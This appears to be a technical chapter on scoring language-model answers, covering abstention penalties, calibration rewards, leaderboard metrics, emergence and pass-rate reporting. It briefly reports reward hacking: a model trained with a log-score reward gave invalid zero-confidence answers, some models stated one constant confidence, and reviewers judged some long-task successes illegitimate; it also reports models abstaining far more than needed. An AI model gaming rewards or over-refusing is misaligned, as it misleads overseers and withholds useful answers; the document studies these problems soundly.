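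A developer who has an answer key should therefore use it. Before relying on a judge, a developer should check it on the kind of answers it will score. On programming problems, answers that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge rated above 0.9 were correct only 74% of the time, because it read the code without running it. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled programs reduced the average gap between the judge's probabilities and the true success rates from 14 points to 9.

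## Scoring answers so that a model says when it does not know

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge estimated the chance that another model's answer was right. A model can also estimate this for its own answer and decline to answer when the chance is low. Whether it learns to do so depends on the score that "I don't know" receives. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking gives "I don't know" zero, the same as a wrong answer, but Chen and colleagues' binary reward gave it full marks on short questions.

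### Why guessing wins

Under right-or-wrong marking, a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or no answer scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average, so guessing is better than declining whenever *p* is above zero. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random is right about one time in 365, so on average it scores higher than a model that admits it does not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compared this to students bluffing in an exam and argued that such marking helps explain why models keep hallucinating, that is, stating plausible falsehoods with confidence. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proves that abstaining is never the best response under such marking, whatever the model believes about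 the possible answers.

Better training data cannot remove the need to abstain. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can teach the model to decline such questions, but only if declining earns more reward than guessing.

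GRPO with a binary reward doesn't train a model to say when it does not know, because wrong answers and "I don't know" get the same score. Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers changes this. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if every other answer in the group is wrong, it reinforces an "I don't know" as strongly under a tiny penalty as under a large one.

Benchmarks create the same incentive when developers use pass rates to choose between models. Kalai and colleagues examined the ten benchmarks that four popular leaderboards covered in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty, including the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses AI judges to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply such as "I don't know", but a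 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors.

### The abstention threshold

The standard remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, then the expected score for answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so the model should answer only if

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold, *t*. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A developer can get a particular threshold by setting the penalty to *L* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). Some multiple-choice exams with four options deduct a third of a point for each error, which gives a threshold of 25%, the chance that a blind guess is right.

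Giving *t* points for an abstention and zero for an error has the same effect, because the expected score is then *p* for answering and *t* for abstaining. Each version is a rescaling of the other, so they always rank models in the same order.

The model's expected score does not jump at the threshold for answering. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the threshold is *t*, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, then answering instead of abstaining changes the expected score by (1 + *L*)(*p* − *t*). The loss from a misjudgement therefore grows with the distance between *p* and *t*. With *L* = 3, the threshold is 75%, so a model that answers when it has a 74% chance of being right loses only 0.04 points on average.

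The penalty can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues give results for two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The scores below are points per 100 questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score, *L* = 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score, *L* = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score, *L* = 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

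On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for an error, *L*, exceeds 0.08 points, about a twelfth of the credit for a right answer. With *L* = 1, both models score worse than a program that always prints "I don't know".

The accuracy ranking didn't show which model knew more. When the researchers told both models to answer every question, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's extra guesses added 5.8 right answers and 55.9 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 9% of those guesses were right. Declining those questions was better for anyone who considers a wrong answer more than a tenth as bad as a right answer is good.

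### Putting the marking rule in the question

A model can't adjust to an undisclosed penalty, so Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which gives the marking rule alongside the question. For example, a question might come with the rule that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

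In February 2026 they tried this with four frontier models on SimpleQA to find out which kind of marking would encourage a developer to adopt a simple protection against hallucination. With this protection, the model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the score without this check, then the score with it. The maximum is 1.

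| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | *L* = 0 stated | *L* = 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but with the rule stated, the check improves every score. At *L* = 0, the researchers replaced the agreement test with a step that picks the better of the two answers, so the gains there show that a second attempt helps, but not that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

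Stating the rule also helped the models without the check. When errors lost 1 point but the question didn't include this penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02. Stating the penalty raised these scores to 0.18 and 0.22. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check they still scored below zero at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right.

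### More abstention without a response to the threshold

A model may abstain more because the prompt mentions abstaining, without comparing anything with the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates the two effects. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints, from three stages in the training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon gave them 500 factual questions with the marking rule from Kalai and colleagues. In some runs, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

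| Stated threshold | Without the "I abstain" line | With it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule stated | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

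The checkpoints also made inconsistent decisions on single questions. A model whose beliefs stay the same should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst checkpoint did so on 40%.

With the line in place, the models behaved more consistently, and declining at a flat rate above 90% could be rational if a model believed that nearly all its answers had less than a 50% chance of being right. The final version of OLMo 3, one of the four models, declined 483 of the 500 questions, and when it had to answer those, it got 32% right. With a penalty of 1, declining all 483 was better than answering them all, but the model gave up about 155 right answers, some of which it could have identified with a better estimate of its own knowledge.

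Poor self-knowledge is only part of the problem. Moon also showed each checkpoint its own answer and a stated probability that it was correct, so the checkpoint only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 on a smaller set of questions. But when Qwen3-14B had to estimate the probability itself, with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed its abstention rate by only 3.4 points.

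One alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each checkpoint in a separate conversation whether its answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probability using labelled questions, and used an ordinary program to compare it with the threshold and decide whether to give the answer. This system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50% it clearly beat always abstaining for all 12 checkpoints, but at the higher thresholds there was little or no difference. The adjustment also has to suit the questions being asked. When Moon fitted it on one trivia dataset and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, the system did worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 75%.

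Training on the stated rule gave mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to over 90%. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But asking for a short reply still made it much less cautious.

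These results are compatible with those of Kalai and colleagues, whose much larger models did respond to the threshold to some extent. They show that a developer can't tell from the abstention rate alone whether a model is following the threshold. A better test is to raise the threshold without changing any other wording and check whether the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of them right.

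### Averaging over every threshold

Suppose a model instead gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and each user decides whether *q* is high enough. A single cutoff at 75% would score a stated confidence of 76% the same as 99%, so the model would have no reason to report its exact confidence. Averaging the score over many cutoffs solves this.

Imagine one user for every threshold *t* between 0 and 1, each of whom uses the answer if *q* is above *t*. A used answer scores 1 − *t* if it is right and −*t* if it is wrong, and an unused answer scores 0. This is the earlier rule with its scores multiplied by 1 − *t*, which leaves the threshold where it was. Only users with thresholds below *q* use the answer, so the averages are

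right answer: ∫₀^*q* (1 − *t*) d*t* = *q* − *q*² ÷ 2

wrong answer: −∫₀^*q* *t* d*t* = −*q*² ÷ 2

Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

score = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared error in this formula is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64.

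If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Suppose a model gives an answer and states the probability that it is right. It gets 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared difference between those points and the stated probability. For a given answer, the model's expected score is highest when it states the true probability. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.36 if it states 60%, 0.20 if it states 100%, and 0.27 if it states 30%. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

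Moon notes that proper scoring rules are weighted mixtures of such threshold scores, apart from scaling and a term that depends only on whether the answer is right. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score, which is ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, puts far more weight on thresholds close to 0 and 1. A developer whose users mostly need between 75% and 95% confidence could give that range more weight. Such a rule would still reward honesty, but imprecise confidence outside the range would affect the score less.

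### Rewarding a right answer and an honest probability

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula above as a training reward. The model reasons, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence. It earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its confidence in either case.

Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence, *q*, equals the chance of being right, *p*. Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Both parts follow from the formula for the expected reward, *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². Setting *q* = *p* makes the second term zero, and the remaining *p*² increases with *p*.

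The second part depends on adding the correctness reward. If the reward consisted only of the Brier term, an honest model would expect −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. The model could then get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. The logarithmic score leaves this loophole open even with the correctness reward, as the expected rewards for honest confidence show:

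| Chance of being right | Brier term alone | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer beats an honest attempt unless the attempt has about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues give the general condition. If S(*p*, 1) and S(*p*, 0) are the penalties for stating *p* when the answer is right and wrong, and λ is the reward for correctness, then

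S(*p*, 1) − S(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every *p*

For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. A larger λ narrows the range of *p* where a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, but no finite value eliminates it.

To test this, researchers trained a model to predict the next draw from one of five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The prompt allowed an invalid answer with zero confidence. Under the log-score reward, the model gave that answer almost every time and got nothing right, while under the Brier reward it got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, where answering a question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, the log-score model didn't collapse into giving invalid answers, so training doesn't always lead a model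 to exploit this loophole.

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

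| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

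Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the Brier version cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. It also lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance on 1,000 test questions. On mathematics, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7%, against 72.9% with the right-or-wrong reward. The gain was smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, whose error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23. Prompting the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered the error to 0.34.

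A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful for deciding when to abstain. A model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would have almost no calibration error if its accuracy were 62.1%, but that figure wouldn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its average squared error would be 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The trained model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. Most of the improvement therefore came from ending blanket overconfidence, and a smaller part came from telling right answers from wrong ones.

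Moon saw the constant answer in practice. Two of three versions of OLMo 3, trained by a different method to state calibrated confidence, stated 29% confidence in about 99% of their answers. Anyone using such a reward should therefore check how much the stated confidence varies, as well as its average error.

### Penalties on a current leaderboard

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, already deducts points for errors. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so *L* = 1. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and gives no answer or an incomplete one to the remaining 9%.

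Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on that original version. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't fully right. The lowest rates it lists are 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most knowledgeable model on the list, but its figures imply a rate of about 57%, so it often guesses when it doesn't know.

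The penalty for errors determines which kind of model is preferable. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would need 68% accuracy to match Claude Fable 5.2's net score of 67. If errors cost 3 points, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall to about 43, and the more cautious model could match it with only 49% accuracy. If they cost 9 points, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29, which is worse than if it never answered. Both lower scores assume that it would keep answering as it does now, but it might become more cautious if the question stated the higher penalty.

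The hallucination rate is a poor target on its own, because a model can lower it by declining to answer almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate. Another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the original version, at 1%.

Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy creates a different problem, because a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Claude Fable 5.2 would earn about 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 index points. Suppose it then correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it currently declines. Accuracy would rise to 80%, but the same number of wrong answers would be a larger share of its failures, raising the hallucination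 rate to 60%. The total would fall to 10.00. The net score doesn't have this problem, because every additional right answer raises it.

### Choosing the penalty, and abstaining too often

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing the meaning of an acronym with misstating how many people an elevator can hold. They note that OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without quantifying the gaps. An open rubric removes the need to choose one number for everyone, but real users rarely state a threshold. A model that follows stated rules perfectly might still misjudge the stakes when nobody mentions them, so a developer needs tests both with and without a stated rule.

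Too high a penalty can stop a model from answering at all. With *L* = 3, a model that is right 40% of the time averages 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 points per answer, so training pushes it towards abstaining. Once all 16 samples for a question are abstentions, they form a zero-signal group, and training on that question can't push the model back towards answering, even if it has become able to answer. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning ended in constant abstention. A developer could start with a small penalty and raise it as accuracy improves. The reward used by Damani and colleagues is less likely to cause this problem, because an answer that honestly reports a 20% chance of being right still earns 0.04 on average, while giving up earns nothing.

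Models can also abstain too often when the stated penalty is low. In a study by Kumaran and colleagues that Moon describes, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a stated threshold of 10%, which meant it should have answered any question it had more than a 10% chance of getting right. Abstaining this often would improve a score that counts only errors.

Deciding what counts as an abstention can also be difficult. Without the "I abstain" line, more than a third of the replies that Moon's AI grader counted as abstentions didn't say so in their first sentence. If *L* = 3, reclassifying one vague reply from an abstention to an error lowers the model's score by three points, so how the grader classifies such replies can determine which of two closely scored models ranks higher.

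Publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions is more useful than publishing a single score. Anyone can then apply the penalty for wrong answers that fits their own use, as in the comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Letting models decline questions on an established test makes these three figures available for more models. Artificial Analysis has done this with a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam.

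## Reporting benchmark results as pass rates or as averages

A benchmark's publisher has to decide how much credit to give partly successful work. A pass rate counts only complete successes, while an average score also includes partial credit. The same improvement can therefore look small by one measure and large by the other.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is *p*^20:

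| Average share of steps right | Tasks fully completed | Gain in completed tasks from one more point per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.3 points |
| 90% | 12% | 3.0 points |
| 95% | 36% | 8.4 points |
| 98% | 67% | 15.0 points |

Increasing per-step accuracy from 90% to 98% raises the pass rate from 12% to 67%. An increase from 50% to 80% improves the average much more but raises the pass rate by only about one point.

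The average doesn't determine the pass rate, because errors tend to cluster in certain tasks. If a task has 20 steps and passing requires getting all of them right, a model with a 90% chance of getting each step right passes about 12% of tasks. A model that gets every step right on half of the tasks and has an 80% chance on each step of the other half also averages 90%, but it passes about 51%.

### Sudden jumps in ability

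This arithmetic is behind a well-known argument about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the reported jumps came from the scoring. They assumed that a model with *N* parameters gets one token right with probability

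exp(−(*N* ÷ *c*)^α)

where *c* and α are constants and α is negative, so the probability rises smoothly towards 1 as models grow. An answer of *L* tokens is fully right with that probability raised to the power *L*. For long answers, this stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then shoots up.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric by scoring the same outputs in two ways. When OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers or added four-digit ones, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. Larger test sets also showed that the small models' accuracy was above chance, where a smaller test set would have recorded zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two measures,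 exact match and multiple-choice marking.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) calculates how much exact-match scoring can delay visible progress. If the error on each field of an answer shrinks in proportion to scale^(−α), with α positive, an answer with *k* fields needs about *k*^(1/α) times the scale of a one-field answer to reach the same pass rate. With α = 0.5, an answer with 20 fields needs about 400 times the scale.

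Some jumps remain under a smoother measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared them by how well they predicted text, not by size. On two multiple-choice exams and a set of school mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell to about 2.2, and then they improved steadily. On the exams, the probability of the correct answer showed the same turning point as accuracy. Du and colleagues didn't report a smooth measure for the mathematics problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain the delay there.

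Chance differences between training runs can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a small model, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and retrained them on the same mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, and the others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The two clusters remained when the researchers measured prediction error instead of accuracy. A larger model learned the format every time. Most published curves show one training run per model size, so a gradual rise in the chance of learning a skill can look like a sudden change at a particular size.

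Smooth measures have a further limitation on multiple-choice tests, where the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but raises the probability of one wrong answer from 8% to 30%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than before. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how common this problem is. On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer rose reliably with training compute for about 90% of questions. After they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, this held for only about 40%. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score recovered little of the lost predictability, because the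 Brier score also depends on the wrong options.

By November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* had concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, citing sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during single training runs. A jump in a pass rate is therefore a reason to check a graded score on the same outputs before deciding what changed.

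### The statistical cost of a cutoff

Turning a graded score into a pass or a fail discards information, so it takes more data to tell two models apart. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because they often reduce a measurement such as blood pressure to "improved" or "not improved". *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* describes two groups whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, a study that compares averages needs 526 people per group. A study that compares the share of each group above a cutoff needs about 60% more, even with the cutoff in the best place, midway between the two averages.

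For small differences, the general formula for the extra data is

data needed with a cutoff ÷ data needed with the average = *F*(1 − *F*) ÷ *f*²

where *F* is the share of results below the cutoff and *f* is the height of the bell curve there, in units of the standard deviation. The ratio is 1.57 for a cutoff at the mean, 2.3 for a cutoff one standard deviation away and 7.6 for one two standard deviations away. The 526 people become about 830, 1,200 and 4,000. A benchmark has tasks in place of people, and testing both models on the same tasks reduces all of these numbers, but a very hard benchmark that counts only full successes still has its cutoff in the expensive place.

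In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured which scores separate language models most reliably. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as how much one model's score varies over its last few saved versions, both divided by the average score. They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. They also tested how often comparing two small models, each trained on a different dataset, correctly predicts which dataset gives the better large model, where guessing would be right half the time.

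| Benchmark | Signal ÷ noise, usual score | Signal ÷ noise, bits per byte | Correct predictions, usual score | Correct predictions, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP, short programs | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

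The gains are largest where small models almost never fully succeed. But Heineman and colleagues use the same score to rank the small models and the large ones when they judge whether a prediction is correct. The table therefore shows that rankings by bits per byte are more stable, but not that they predict which model will solve more problems.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested that stronger claim in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They ran 18 models on expert solutions to hard problems and used 80 statistics to measure how well each model predicted the next token. A weighted combination of these statistics ranked the models on benchmarks it hadn't been fitted to, with an average correlation of 0.81 with their real accuracy. The correlation was 0.54 for the best single statistic and only 0.36 for prediction error on ordinary web text. All of these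 measures are smooth, so a smooth score is useful only if it also comes from the right task.

Such measures are better suited to decisions inside a company than to public leaderboards, because a developer could raise a model's score by training it to imitate the style of expert solutions, without necessarily improving its ability to solve problems.

### When only finished work is useful

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created to measure how far AI can automate paid work, counts only finished work that a client would accept, because a program that does 90% of its job may be worth nothing to the person who ordered it. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 freelance projects that took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, from 23 fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with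 the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

The best rate was 2.5% in October 2025. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best rate of 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the rise comes from better tools and a second agent that criticizes the first one's drafts.

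Suppose, for illustration, that every project had 20 independent requirements. The three automation rates would then correspond to meeting 83%, 91% and 96% of requirements. The share of requirements met would have risen steadily, but clients would have gone from rejecting nearly every project to accepting two in five.

The early pass rates were too low to separate models well. A 2.5% pass rate on 240 projects is only six successes, so one more or one fewer could change the order of the leading models. The pass rate also did not reflect improvements that fell short of the cutoff, which a graded score would have recorded. For example, the Center for AI Safety describes an engagement ring that Claude Fable 5 designed much better than earlier models had, though still not to a professional standard.

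Grading against a strict standard also requires a capable judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and set its cutoff so that it accepted about as much of the older models' work as people did, 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of the work, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models well, but it was too lenient. One likely cause is that it missed flaws visible only in the submitted files. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model in its file was malformed. Another likely cause is that newer models produce more work just short of the standard, so the same leniency lets more failures through.

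### How long a task, and how reliably

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* combines pass/fail marking with a graded scale. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert. It runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which its estimated chance of success is 50% and 80%. These lengths measure difficulty, not how long the AI works.

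The estimated time horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 1.5 hours at 80% for the best public models of February and March 2026. For models that companies were using internally, the estimates were at least 16 hours and 3 to 4 hours, respectively. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 80% horizon leaves more room to measure stronger models. The 80% estimate for the public models was also more precise, with a range of 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 5 to 61 hours at 50%.

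Many users would want a success rate closer to 99%. On the type of curve METR uses, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. Going from 1.5 hours to 12 is three doublings, over which the odds fall from 4:1 (80%) to 1:1 (50%). Extending the curve to odds of 99:1 gives a task length of about 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

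The method depends on longer tasks being harder. This holds for METR's software tasks but not for the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stay flat or rise slightly as tasks take professionals longer. METR's pass marks also need checking, because in the report that Metavert describes, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

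### Any of several tries, or every one

A pass rate from single attempts doesn't show whether a model always fails on the same tasks or sometimes fails on all of them. Repeated attempts do. Pass@k needs only one success in *k* attempts. A stricter measure, often written pass^k, requires all *k* to succeed, which has a probability of *p*^*k* if the model's chance on the task is *p*. For either measure, the benchmark score is the average over tasks. Suppose model A always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others, while model B has a 60% chance on every task:

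| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 60% |
| At least one success in four | 50% | 97% |
| Four successes in four | 50% | 13% |

B is better for someone who can check the results and keep a good one, as with a program that has a full set of tests. A is better for an unattended nightly job, provided it is a job A can do.

Real models are neither fully consistent on each task nor equally likely to succeed on every task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, it would on average pass 50% of all the tasks on a single attempt, 66% at least once in six attempts, and 34% on all six. A model with a 50% chance on every task would on average pass 98% at least once in six attempts and 2% on all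 six.

If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* recorded attempts, the estimated chance that it would succeed on all *k* tries is C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*), which is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the record all succeeded. Pass@k can be calculated from the same record, so publishing both takes no extra runs.

### When developers select on the headline figure

When developers choose between versions of a model using the figure they plan to publish, a pass rate favours versions that finish tasks that are nearly complete, and an average favours versions that collect easy partial credit. Verma compared several methods of stabilizing training and found that the best one depended on the measure. COMBO had the best accuracy on held-out questions after 40 steps, but GSPO reached the highest training reward within 100 steps, and COMBO came fourth on that measure. Verma recommends choosing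 the measure and the training budget before the comparison, and preferring a score on held-out questions to the training reward.

Selection also exaggerates the winner's score. Suppose ten versions all have a true pass rate of 50% and their test results vary independently. The best of the ten will score about 53% on average on 500 questions, and about 63% on 36 questions. Verma saw a similar gap when a search agent that had scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions scored 55.6% on 500. Testing the chosen version on fresh questions removes this bias.

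More questions don't help if the training itself gives variable results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two training methods, a developer needs about

*n* = 15.7 × σ² ÷ Δ²

separate training runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs. In Verma's experiments σ was about 5 points, so a 5-point gain needed 16 runs per method and a 2-point gain nearly 100. Few developers can afford that, and a one-run improvement of 2 points is weak evidence under any scoring rule.

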